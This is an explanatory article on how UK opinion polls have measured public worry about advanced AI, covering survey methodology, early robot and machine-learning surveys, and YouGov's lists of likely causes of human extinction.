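# How UK opinion polls have measured public worry about advanced AI

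## How is a UK poll about AI risk carried out?

Since at least 2016, pollsters have asked people in Britain whether artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity, a worry that some AI researchers hold. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), a report by the research firm Public First, summarised the worry as being that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI system pursues only the goals its makers intend, and that hostile groups could use a powerful system as a weapon. To learn how far the wider public shares this worry, pollsters pick one or two thousand people who resemble the adult population, ask them all the same questions, and use the answers to estimate what everyone would say.

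A UK poll about AI risk goes through much the same stages as a poll on any other subject. A client commissions the poll, and the polling firm drafts the questions, chooses a sample, collects the answers, adjusts the results and publishes tables. AI adds a difficulty because some questions are about machines that may not exist yet and that many respondents have never had reason to talk about.

### Defining the terms

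Advanced AI means the most capable systems at a given time and any more capable ones, including hypothetical machines that match or exceed human ability. Human-level AI, which specialists also call artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do nearly any intellectual task that a person can. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. Extinction risk is the chance that something kills all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, so a person can rate the existential risk from AI as high and the extinction risk as low.

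Respondents may not see any of these definitions. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) reported a survey of 1,452 adults in Great Britain for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They asked about "the extinction of humanity" without defining it, and their question did not mention AI. They defined AI only when they sorted the answers, putting any reference to robots, AI or artificial intelligence in the AI category. They therefore counted fear of armed robots and fear of a superintelligence in the same category.

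In a late 2024 survey for *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), an independent research agency, gave respondents a definition of AI and then asked about particular uses of it, such as driverless cars, facial recognition in policing and the assessment of cancer risk. When questions name specific uses, respondents have much the same thing in mind, but this approach suits questions about present technology better than questions about extinction.

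People's existing ideas about AI can influence their answers even when a poll defines its terms carefully. Dupont and colleagues asked about human-level AI, which their report describes as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities across all types of cognitive task. Yet 49% of their respondents thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, and 21% believed in March 2023 that human-level AI already existed. Two people who give the same answer about the dangers of human-level AI may therefore have different kinds of AI in mind.

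### Commissioning

Many kinds of organisation pay for polls about AI. Government departments, charities and universities fund research on the NatCen panel, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute commissioned the 2024 survey. Think tanks such as Rethink Priorities run their own surveys. Media organisations buy polls for their stories, companies buy them for publicity, and campaign groups buy them to support their arguments. Polling firms sometimes pay for polls themselves.

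The client's motive affects what gets asked. The British Polling Council, an association of UK polling firms, says in its *FAQs About Polling* that news organisations may want publicity but also have an interest in accuracy, while pressure groups often commission polls to "prove" that the majority agrees with them. Even without biased wording, such a poll may cover only one aspect of an issue. A campaign against AI development, for instance, could ask about the technology's dangers but not its uses in medicine.

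Cost also limits which questions pollsters can include. Someone had asked Rethink Priorities to add an open question about extinction, which respondents answer in their own words, to its large Pulse survey. Elsey and Moss explain that typed answers take too long, and therefore cost too much, for a survey of that size. Rethink Priorities instead ran a separate two-minute survey of about 1,500 people.

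### Drafting the questions

Pollsters have several ways to ask about the same fear. In simplified form, the wordings run like this:

| Format | Simplified wording | How people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger list | "Which of these, if any, are most likely to cause human extinction?" | Tick up to three items on a list that includes nuclear war, climate change and AI |
| Open question | "What do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" | Type an answer, with no options on the screen |
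| Direct question | "Could AI cause human extinction in the next 100 years?" | Answer about AI alone |
| Graded scale | "How worried are you about AI?" | Very, fairly, not very or not at all worried |
| Forced choice | "Should governments slow AI development down, or let it continue at its current pace?" | Pick one of the two |

Asking people to choose from a list of dangers measures their worry about AI relative to other threats. YouGov, for example, has asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Because the number of picks is limited, the share who choose AI can fall when a war breaks out, even if nobody has become less worried about AI. A list also prompts people with dangers they might never have considered. An open question gives no such prompts, so it measures salience, or how readily a subject comes to mind. Elsey and Moss used this format when they asked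 for three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". An open question misses people who don't think of AI themselves but would call it dangerous if somebody raised it.

Pollsters also have to sort open answers into categories. Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of danger, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, assigned each answer to a category, rated how well it fitted, and then checked its own assignments in a second pass. A human coder then confirmed or changed the results.

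A single poll can combine formats. Dupont and colleagues showed respondents a list of dangers and asked which ones worried them for the next fifty years, then which ones carried a real risk of causing a breakdown in human civilisation over that period. Finally, they asked for the probability that an advanced AI could cause human extinction within a hundred years. The three results are not interchangeable, because each question measures something different and the last covers twice as long a period.

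Some rules for wording questions apply to every format. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) recommends everyday language, because people who meet jargon tend to answer "don't know" or, worse, answer at random. It also warns against asking two questions in one. Someone who disagrees that "the government should slow AI down because it will take jobs" may oppose slowing AI down, or may favour slowing it for a different reason.

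Pollsters must also decide how to treat people who have no view. Dupont and colleagues reported that 21% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. Elsewhere in the same report the figure is 27%, because it excludes people who gave no opinion. The difference implies that roughly a fifth to a quarter of respondents gave none.

### Choosing the sample

The pollster next decides whom the sample should represent. The United Kingdom consists of Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) and Northern Ireland. Many pollsters leave out Northern Ireland, mainly because its political system is different, and the British Polling Council asks them to describe such results as the views of people in Great Britain. Elsey and Moss wanted a British sample, so they removed 35 people who reported living in Northern Ireland, while Dupont and colleagues set out to represent UK adults.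 The choice rarely makes much difference to a national figure. Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK's population, so if opinion there differed by 20 points from opinion in Great Britain, including it would change the result by about 0.6 points. The minimum age for "adults" also varies. YouGov adjusts its results to match people aged 18 and over, while the example poll in the Market Research Society's guidance, *How to read opinion polls* (2024), starts at 16.

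Most published polls draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. YouGov, Opinium and Public First have all polled the public about AI this way. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, any adult can join its panel, and the firm recruits through advertising and partnerships with websites. Members provide details about themselves when they join, and they earn points for completing surveys, which they can exchange for small sums of money. For each poll, YouGov invites a group that matches the population on age, gender, education and other traits, and only those invited can take part. YouGov also lets any visitor to its website answer its daily questions, but it excludes those visitors from the final results. This matters because people who seek out a question about AI probably care about AI more than most.

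Probability panels recruit their members through random selection. The research company Ipsos recruits for its KnowledgePanel by drawing addresses at random from the Postcode Address File, a list of UK postal addresses. It sends each selected household three mailings, and up to two people aged 16 or over may join (Ipsos, 2022). Households without internet access receive a free tablet and a basic connection, so that the panel also includes people who were not already online. According to Ipsos' *UK KnowledgePanel*, the panel has more than 25,000 members, and every UK household has a known chance of selection.

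The NatCen Opinion Panel recruits its members from people who have already taken part in a random survey such as British Social Attitudes, a long-running study of public opinion. In a random survey, the chances of being selected are known but need not be equal. For the 2025 round of British Social Attitudes, for example, NatCen (2026) drew extra addresses in Wales, Northern Ireland and the most deprived parts of England and Scotland. The selection was also not perfectly random where one address held several households, because the household that opened the letter first and decided to take part was in effect the one selected. NatCen estimates that this happens at about 1% of addresses and expects it to matter very little.

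Some members of a randomly recruited panel do not answer a given survey. NatCen invited 5,650 panel members to its 2024 survey on AI, and 3,513 completed it, a response rate of 62%. This rate leaves out everyone who ignored the original invitation to join the panel.

Elsey and Moss recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online platform where researchers find people for paid studies. Prolific's users opt in, as YouGov's do, but the researchers write and run the survey themselves. Prolific filled quotas for age, sex and ethnicity based on the census, and each respondent received 30p for a task of about two minutes. Respondents didn't learn the subject until they started, so nobody could join because of an interest in extinction.

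### Fieldwork and weighting

Online polls are quick to carry out. YouGov typically collects its answers in one to five days, and Elsey and Moss took three, from 31 July to 2 August 2024. NatCen kept its 2024 survey open for a month and conducted 222 of the interviews by telephone. Its general panel survey in summer 2025 was open for a similar period and completed 2,083 interviews (NatCen, 2025). A quick poll can measure opinion just after an event, but it relies on whoever can be reached in a couple of days.

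Pollsters exclude some responses from their results. YouGov discards those from people who finish too fast, contradict themselves or give the same reply to question after question. Rethink Priorities began with 1,496 respondents and removed four who failed an attention check, five who wrote nonsense or nothing, and the 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, leaving 1,452.

The sample will still not match the population exactly, so the pollster weights it, counting some people more and others less. In the simplest case, a person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In Whiteley's example from *Nigel Farage attacks YouGov over low polling figures*, 4% of the population identifies as black but only 2% of the sample does, so each black respondent counts twice.

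Weighting by several traits is harder, because correcting for region can upset the correction for age. Pollsters commonly use raking, in which a computer adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the traits match. Public First raked its 2023 sample by age and gender together, by region, and by social grade, a classification based on occupation. Elsey and Moss used age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and vote at the 2024 general election.

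Too many graduates on a panel will skew a poll's results only if graduates' views on AI differ from other people's and the pollster does not weight by education. Pollsters cannot weight by everything. People who enjoy online surveys may differ from others in curiosity or ease with technology, and there may be no reliable population figures for those traits to weight against.

### The margin of error

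Suppose that half the people in a poll of 2,000 say AI worries them. A different 2,000 people would have given a slightly different figure. The margin of error is the range within which such chance differences usually fall, where "usually" conventionally means 95 samples in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the fraction of people who give the answer, and n is the sample size. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For a result of 50% in a sample of 2,000, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, whose square root is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0219. The margin of error is therefore about 2.2 percentage points either way, which gives a range from 47.8% to 52.2%.

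Increasing the sample size reduces the margin of error by less and less. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of 3.1 points, but getting it down to one point takes 9,604 people, according to Full Fact's *Polls, Damn Polls and Statistics*. The margin is smaller for small percentages, such as 1.3 points for a result of 10% in a sample of 2,000. It is much larger for small groups within a sample. The British Polling Council estimates that a national sample of 1,000 contains about 60 people of Asian background, and a result of 50% among 60 people has a margin of nearly 13 points.

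Comparing polls over time takes extra care because chance affects both results. For two separate samples of 1,000 and results near 50%, a London School of Economics blog post gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points on the difference. The same calculation for two samples of 2,000 gives 3.1 points. A rise in worry about AI from 50% to 53% between two polls of either size could therefore be due to chance alone.

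The margin of error formula assumes random selection. It does not strictly apply to an opt-in panel, because nobody knows what chance a given person had of joining. NatCen presents the proper use of confidence intervals, the ranges the formula produces, as an advantage of its own panel. The British Polling Council accepts that the formula does not strictly apply to samples that aren't random, but says that quota samples have historically had errors of similar size. Weighting also makes results more variable, even in a random sample, because a few people may each count as two or three. If uneven weights left a sample of 2,000 with the precision of 1,500, the margin would grow from 2.2 to 2.5 points. Elsey and Moss allowed for this when they calculated their ranges.

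The formula does not cover every source of error. A loaded question, or a panel that attracts an unrepresentative mix of people, will skew every poll that uses it in the same direction, and interviewing more people will not help. Election polls give some idea of the size of the problem. The British Polling Council requires its members to state, when they publish voting polls, that there is a nine in ten chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate. If chance were the only source of error, nine in ten polls with a random sample of 2,000 would put a party with 30% support within about 1.7 points of its true figure. Part of the gap comes from problems specific to elections, such as predicting who will vote. Polls on AI do not have those problems, but there is no election result to check them against.

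### Publishing the results

What a reader can check depends largely on the British Polling Council, which began work in November 2004. YouGov, Opinium, Ipsos and Public First all appear in the British Polling Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025). Under the British Polling Council's *Objects And Rules*, any published result from a member's social or political poll must come with the name of the client, the dates, the method of interviewing, the population it represents, the sample size, the area it covers and the percentages behind any conclusion. Within two working days the firm must also put the details on its website:

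- how it chose the sample;
- tables with the exact questions in the order respondents saw them, and every answer option;
- the number of respondents before and after weighting;
- how it weighted the data, and where the target figures came from.

Polls done for a company's publicity need not meet the two-day deadline, but the polling firm must release the data to anyone who makes a reasonable request.

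In a poll on AI, the order of the questions deserves as much attention as the percentages. Answering five questions about killer robots may affect how someone answers a sixth on regulation, so the tables should show the order in which the questions were asked. A client who commissions a poll privately and then publishes part of it may keep the rest confidential, unless the unpublished questions bear on the published ones or cast doubt on them. At the January 2025 meeting, the council's officers proposed extending the requirement to disclose such questions to all polls. Members objected to the requirement itself. Luke Tryl of the research group More in Common argued that it could discourage clients from testing different messages, while Anthony Wells of YouGov pointed to the risk of clients "lying by omission". The officers agreed to write a new draft.

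Compliance with the duty to name the client came into question in September 2026. The Times and the Telegraph had published, without mentioning Reform UK, three polls that the firm JL Partners conducted for the political party, according to PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026), an opinion article by the head of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations. The council said there had clearly been breaches of the rule, in a statement quoted in Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions*. Nobody had suggested that the figures were wrong, but readers could not consider the client's interests when judging them.

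Membership of the British Polling Council does not guarantee a poll's quality. The council's *Making A Complaint* states that it does not judge sampling methods or question wording, and refers such complaints to bodies such as the Market Research Society. A member can publish a badly slanted question about AI and still comply with the council's rules, provided it prints the question in full. Members must keep their tables online for one year, or five for voting polls, and after that need only supply them on request, so anyone who wants to check an early poll on AI may have to write to the firm.

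## What were the British asked about AI before ChatGPT?

Before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, pollsters mostly asked the British about work that AI might do within a few years, such as driving cars or diagnosing disease, and about its effect on jobs. In the main surveys of the period, human survival came up only in a 2016 YouGov poll for the British Science Association, a charity that promotes science, and in a list of possible causes of extinction that YouGov first showed people in 2016 and repeated in later years.

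### Early questions about robots

In 2013 Sciencewise, a government-funded programme for consulting the public about science, published reports on attitudes to robots. According to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*, most people in the UK thought robots were good for society and could solve many of its problems. They had doubts about robots' effect on jobs and about using them in warfare or to care for children and elderly people. Many of the findings came from a 2012 Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion surveys.

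Ipsos MORI, as the UK arm of Ipsos was then called, asked about robots again in its 2014 survey Public Attitudes to Science. Its 2017 paper *Public views of Machine Learning* gives some of the results. Support for robots was 87% for space exploration and 81% for manufacturing, but only 18% for looking after elderly people and 14% for looking after children. The wording also made a large difference. 72% supported military or security robots in general, but only 53% supported the specific example of unmanned planes in military operations.

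These questions were about robots as tools. There is no known British poll from before 2016 on whether intelligent machines could threaten humanity, although a polling firm's archive may contain one. YouGov did ask Americans about this after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI. It found that 38% of people under 30 thought AI would put human life at risk, compared with 17% of those over 65.

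### The British Science Association poll

A British Science Association poll published in March 2016 found that 36% of people thought AI posed a threat to the long-term survival of humanity. YouGov collected more than 2,000 responses for the poll. Business Insider's news report on it, *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), included earlier warnings about AI. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others had warned about machines far more intelligent than people.

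For a random sample of 2,000, the margin of error on that figure would be about 2.1 points. Uncertainty about the exact wording is a bigger reason for caution. Business Insider wrote of the "rise" of AI, whereas Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) referred to its "development". Michael Szollosy, the robotics researcher who wrote the Robohub article, pointed out that the association had not linked to the full survey. Without it, a reader cannot tell how many of the other 64% disagreed and how many had no opinion, or whether respondents had just answered a question about robots taking jobs.

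The other published results were about work and daily life. About 60% expected robots or AI programs to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Most would not trust a robot to fly a commercial aircraft (62%) or perform surgery (53%), but 70% wanted robots to monitor crops. Only 28% of men and 17% of women were optimistic about the development of robots.

Official reactions also focused on jobs. David Willetts, the association's chair, said the public's fears "need to be listened to", but he argued that AI was failing to fill vacant jobs quickly enough. The UK-RAS Network, which represents robotics researchers, cited a European Commission report that had found no evidence that automation raised or lowered employment. Neither responded to the 36% who were worried about survival. Business Insider reported that many AI developers thought machines were still decades away from human-level intelligence.

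Szollosy compared the poll with a 2014 Eurobarometer in which 64% of people had a generally positive view of robots. He wrote that adding this to the 36% who saw a threat "just about accounts for everyone". But the two figures come from different surveys that asked different questions, and someone can like robots while fearing what AI may eventually do. He acknowledged that his comparisons were very rough.

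The format of the question probably also affected the result. In the same year, YouGov showed people a list of possible causes of extinction, and only 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence".

### The Royal Society's study of machine learning

In November 2015 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, launched a project on machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following fixed instructions. It wanted to raise awareness of the technology and learn what the public thought of uses that already existed or might arrive within five to ten years. It commissioned a survey from Ipsos MORI, and none of the questions mentioned human survival. Interviewers visited 978 people aged 15 and over at home in Great Britain between 22 January and 8 February 2016.

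Only 9% of respondents had heard of "machine learning", and 3% said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about it. The interviewers then read out a definition and described eight technologies that use it, and 89% of respondents had heard of at least one. Of those, 75% had learned about the technologies from mainstream media such as television and newspapers, and 21% from entertainment, including science fiction.

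Next, the interviewers explained that machine learning could help to diagnose diseases, but that a computer's learning "is not always perfect" and could be dangerous if the computer made a decision instead of a human. In response, 29% said the benefits were bigger than the risks, 29% said the opposite and 36% called them equal. This introduction presented the danger as a machine making mistakes and didn't mention a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goals, so respondents would have had to think of that risk themselves.

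Views on the eight technologies varied widely:

| Technology | Benefits bigger | Equal | Risks bigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Analysis of medical records to help diagnosis | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Robots that help in the home, for example with older people | 38% | 28% | 28% |
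| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Adverts based on web browsing | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Computers that invest in the stock market | 18% | 31% | 41% |

Better-off respondents were generally more positive about these technologies, except military robots. In the highest social grades, 56% thought the risks of military robots were bigger, compared with 37% in the lowest.

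Press coverage did not always match these figures. Rodriguez (2017), in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, reported that people were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than in systems for policing or diagnosis. The survey supports this for cars, but opinion on home robots was almost the same as on medical diagnosis. The ranking may have come from the project's group discussions, which covered the prediction of crime patterns. This was not one of the eight technologies in the survey.

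Ipsos MORI also ran a small experiment on human control. It asked half the sample to imagine a computer investing their retirement savings without anyone's approval, and 24% were comfortable with that. The other half imagined an adviser deciding whether to authorise each investment, and 34% were comfortable, though most were still uncomfortable. The margin of error on the difference is a little under 6 points, so the 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

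The group discussions gave people more time to think. In March 2016, 55 people attended weekend workshops in London and Birmingham, and another 18 joined evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. At first, many pictured robots that could learn. One person in Birmingham said there was "no way on this earth" that a computer could learn to make its own decisions. After discussing examples in health, transport, policing and other fields, participants raised four broad concerns: that the technology could harm people, replace them, restrict their choices or make their experiences less personal. Many considered physical injury the most important risk and wanted driverless cars to pass tests on icy roads and in heavy rain. Ipsos MORI then ran an online community of 244 people, whose members were least comfortable with machines looking after children.

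Human extinction is not among the four concerns, but the organisers had introduced machine learning through everyday uses, which gave participants little reason to mention extinction. After some discussion, most participants also decided that machine learning was different from artificial intelligence. Their fairly relaxed view of machine learning is therefore weak evidence of how they felt about advanced AI.

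### "Scary Robots"

*Scary Robots*, published in 2019, was the first detailed British study of hopes and fears about more powerful AI. A House of Lords committee had argued the year before that many of these hopes and fears were "out of kilter with reality". Cave and Dihal, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and Coughlan, of the BBC, wanted to find out what the public believed. The centre was also studying stories about AI with the Royal Society, which led to the society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*.

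The market research firm GfK surveyed 1,078 online panel members for the BBC. Respondents who had heard of AI described it in their own words, then read a definition that mentioned speech recognition, decision-making and translation. Next they saw eight short statements in random order, each describing something AI "might" do. Cave and Dihal had drawn these from their earlier analysis of English-language stories about intelligent machines, in which they paired each of four hopes with a fear.

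Respondents rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. They used the same bands to classify a statement as unlikely or likely to come true.

| What AI might do | Heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Transform medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
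| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

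Only the first two statements caused more excitement than concern. Smarter weapons and a perfect AI friend worried more people than they excited, even though the researchers had classed both as hopes.

The last statement comes closest to the worry about advanced AI. Nearly half of respondents had heard the idea, and 30% thought it likely, against 16% who thought it unlikely. Between 20% and 23%, depending on age group, expected it to affect them in their lifetime. Cave and colleagues called this story "Uprising", but respondents read only that computers might become more powerful than "us". Some may have pictured a war against machines, and others better chess programs or technology companies with too much influence. The wording leaves open whether anyone would be hurt, so the 45% who were concerned can't be compared directly with the 36% who saw a threat to survival in 2016.

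The 15% of the sample who had not heard of AI, or weren't sure, skipped the remaining questions. If the published figures exclude them, as the design suggests, the 45% who were concerned about more powerful computers would be about 38% of the whole sample. Cave and colleagues acknowledged that two of the fears they asked about overlapped. They had meant the statement about replacing people to be mainly about jobs, but it also mentioned relationships and socialising, so nobody can tell which of these caused the concern.

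### What people understood by AI

Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words before seeing a definition, 42% wrote about computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. A quarter mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues worried that picturing AI as a robot would lead people to think about armed machines and overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

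Pollsters often asked about AI and robots together. In February 2017 YouGov asked 10,020 adults which view was closer to their own, the fear that "developments in robotics and artificial intelligence" would cause huge job losses or the belief that technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. Kantar, which later ran Public Attitudes to Science, treated AI, robots and data as a single topic. In 2017 the software-testing company SQS asked 2,000 British adults a question based on films about robots that kill. International Business Times' *Rise of the Terminator?* led with the finding that 62% believed killer robots would become a reality.

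People do not even agree on what counts as a robot. When YouGov showed people a list of technologies, 61% counted automated machines such as driverless cars and robot vacuum cleaners as robots, and 49% counted assistants such as Alexa or Siri. About one in five included self-checkout tills and cash machines. People answering a question about "robots and AI" could therefore be thinking of anything from a supermarket till to a killer robot in a film.

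By the end of the 2010s, most people had heard of AI. In April 2019, BEIS, then the government's business department, surveyed 2,467 people in Great Britain online for its *AI PR survey*. It found that 63% said they knew something about AI, 12% said they knew a lot, and 7% had never heard of it. Men were much more likely than women to claim some knowledge (73% against 53%). Awareness of AI was far higher than the 9% who had heard of machine learning three years earlier, mostly because AI is a famous term and machine learning is a technical one. All these figures rely on people's own estimates of what they know, and those who said they knew "something" might have known only what they had seen in a film.

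### Broader questions up to late 2022

Some pollsters asked about AI's overall effect on the country or the world. In January 2018 YouGov asked 5,454 adults whether the rise of AI would be positive or negative for the UK economy, after telling them that the UK wanted to lead in "safe and ethical" AI. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds work on safety, asked in its international World Risk Poll whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years.

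A help-or-harm question gives researchers a simple way to compare optimism between countries, but it is a poor guide to fear of extinction. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also sees a 5% chance of disaster could reasonably answer "mostly help", while someone who expects nothing worse than unemployment might answer "mostly harm". The 20-year limit also excludes dangers that people expect later, whereas the British Science Association's result was about humanity's long-term survival.

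The government began tracking public attitudes to data and AI before ChatGPT appeared. Its tracker repeats questions at intervals, so the early waves provide a baseline for measuring later changes in opinion. *Drivers?* (2022), a paper by Theos, a think tank that studies religion and society, explored which human roles AI could take over. It drew on a YouGov survey of 5,000 UK adults and interviews with more than 100 experts.

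The last large survey of the period, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, began in November 2022 and covered more than 4,000 adults in Britain. It asked about their awareness and experience of particular uses of AI, the advantages and disadvantages they saw, and how they wanted the technology regulated. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after the survey opened, so only some of the answers predate it.

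## Where does AI rank in lists of dangers to humanity?

When pollsters show people in Britain a list of possible causes of human extinction, AI ranks below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, though it used to rank even lower. YouGov has asked the public several times to choose the most likely causes, and the share who picked "robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without showing a list, and about 9% of people mentioned AI.

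None of these percentages is the share of people who think AI is dangerous. The results are easier to interpret with an understanding of how pollsters build these lists.

### What goes on the list

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults in Great Britain which of ten possible causes, "if any", were "the most likely to cause human extinction". People could select up to three. YouGov then asked about each of the ten threats in turn, and whether the government should develop "realistic contingency plans" for it.

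| Possible cause | Chose it as one of the likeliest | Wanted the government to plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 43% | 79% |
| Global warming or climate change | 42% | 81% |
| A pandemic | 30% | 84% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 25% | 57% |
| An extreme seismic event (volcano or tsunami) | 23% | 61% |
| The bees dying out | 16% | 72% |
| A solar flare | 7% | 46% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 7% | 43% |
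| A religious apocalypse | 5% | 20% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 15% |

Another 3% chose "other" and 14% didn't know. AI shared seventh place with solar flares.

How a pollster divides up the dangers affects which one ranks highest. Just before showing the list, YouGov asked whether extinction was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. Environmental causes led by 51% to 27%, yet nuclear war was the most common choice from the list. One reason may be that the list had five environmental options, so people who expected that kind of disaster spread their choices among them.

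Only one option named AI, and some fears about AI could fit under another. Someone worried that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might choose "a pandemic", and someone worried about computers launching missiles might choose "nuclear war". The label "robots/artificial intelligence" also suggests a particular kind of danger. Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* described the 5% who chose this option in 2016 as expecting a "robot uprising". Some respondents may have read the label the same way, particularly as the 2016 list also included zombies.

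### Why a limit of three matters

When a poll limits how many dangers people can choose, the score for each danger depends partly on how worried people are about the others. Suppose people can choose three, and everyone in Britain thinks that nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending humanity, climate change 8%, a pandemic 6% and AI 5%. AI would score 0%, even though everyone saw some danger in it. If everyone then raised their estimate for AI to 7%, it would replace pandemics among their three choices and score 100%. Real opinions differ, so real results change more gradually, but worry about a danger can still grow for years without showing up in the results, and then seem to rise suddenly.

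Limiting how many threats people can choose can change which group appears most worried about AI, as YouGov's tables from January 2022 show. When YouGov limited the number of likely causes of extinction people could choose, 10% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019 chose AI, compared with 6% of Labour voters and 3% of Liberal Democrats. The order reversed when YouGov asked which threats people supported contingency plans for, with no limit on the number. Plans for AI were supported by 54% of Liberal Democrats, 43% of Labour voters and 39% of Conservatives.

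The likely explanation is climate change. Only 30% of Conservatives chose it, compared with 61% of Labour voters and 54% of Liberal Democrats, so more Conservatives had a choice left for something else. Liberal Democrats may also be keener on government planning in general, so the reversal doesn't prove that they feared AI more. The tables include only 156 Liberal Democrats, but the gaps between them and Conservatives on both questions are large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

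Elsey and Moss suspected something similar in their 2024 survey for Rethink Priorities, which also limited people to three answers. Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Reform voters were also much less likely than others to mention climate change, and Elsey and Moss suggested that this may have left those voters room for a less obvious danger. They advised caution about the finding and proposed asking people to rate every danger separately.

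People don't always use all their choices. The percentages in the January 2022 list add up to 203, not counting "don't know", and 86% of respondents chose at least one cause, so those respondents chose about 2.4 causes each on average.

Public First has seen the same habit in questions with no such limit. In a survey for a report on AI risks, Dupont (2023) asked people to select every listed technology they thought likely to exist within 30 years, and 43% selected a computer program as intelligent as a human. When a separate poll asked directly whether this was likely, 72% said yes. Dupont commented that people tend to pick a few examples from a list rather than everything they agree with. A low score for AI on a list can therefore reflect how people fill in lists as well as what they think of AI.

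Fewer people pick AI when they are allowed fewer choices. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and only 4% picked AI. About six weeks later, 17% of Britons in the YouGov poll included AI among up to three choices. Views may differ between the two countries, but allowing one choice instead of three would lower the figure even if they did not.

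### Extinction when?

YouGov's list question doesn't specify a period, so a respondent could be thinking of the next decade or the next million years. This matters because some dangers become more likely over longer periods. A large asteroid, for example, is unlikely to hit the Earth this century but will probably hit it within tens of millions of years. Elsey and Moss asked about the next 100 years. In their March 2023 survey for Public First, Dupont and colleagues asked about the next 50.

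Answers about AI can depend heavily on the period a poll asks about. In the American survey by Rethink Priorities, 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, compared with 22% for fifty years. A poll that asks only about the near future does not count people who expect the danger to come later.

Answers about time are not very consistent either. In January 2022, YouGov asked how many years it would take for humans to die out, and 3% said less than 100. It then asked respondents whether an extinction event was likely in their own lifetime, and 9% said it was, although almost all adults have less than 100 years left to live. Some of these people must have contradicted themselves or been thinking of an "extinction event" that doesn't kill everyone.

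Looser wording, which could cover disasters that leave plenty of survivors, raises the figure further. In another YouGov poll, of 1,745 people, 23% thought an "apocalyptic disaster" was likely to strike the world in their lifetime, according to Christian Today's *One in four Brits expect an apocalyptic disaster in their lifetime*.

Some people may not take the word "extinction" literally when they choose from a list. Climate change came first or second in every British survey described here that published a full ranking, but many who study extinction risk would put it much lower. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which counts AI and catastrophic pandemics as the world's two most pressing problems, discussed a similar American poll in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It called climate change tremendously harmful but not very likely to cause human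 extinction. Respondents who chose climate change may view the science differently, or they may be choosing the problems they consider most serious.

### From 5% to 17%

YouGov first used its list in September 2016. Nuclear war came top with 38%, followed by climate change (31%), pandemics (27%) and a meteor strike (26%). AI was chosen by 5%, and zombies and an alien invasion by 2% each. The headline on YouGov's article presented the 38% as people who thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause. That is slightly misleading, because respondents could name up to three likely causes, and those who named nuclear war may have thought another was more likely. Similarly, the 5% who chose AI did not necessarily consider it the greatest danger.

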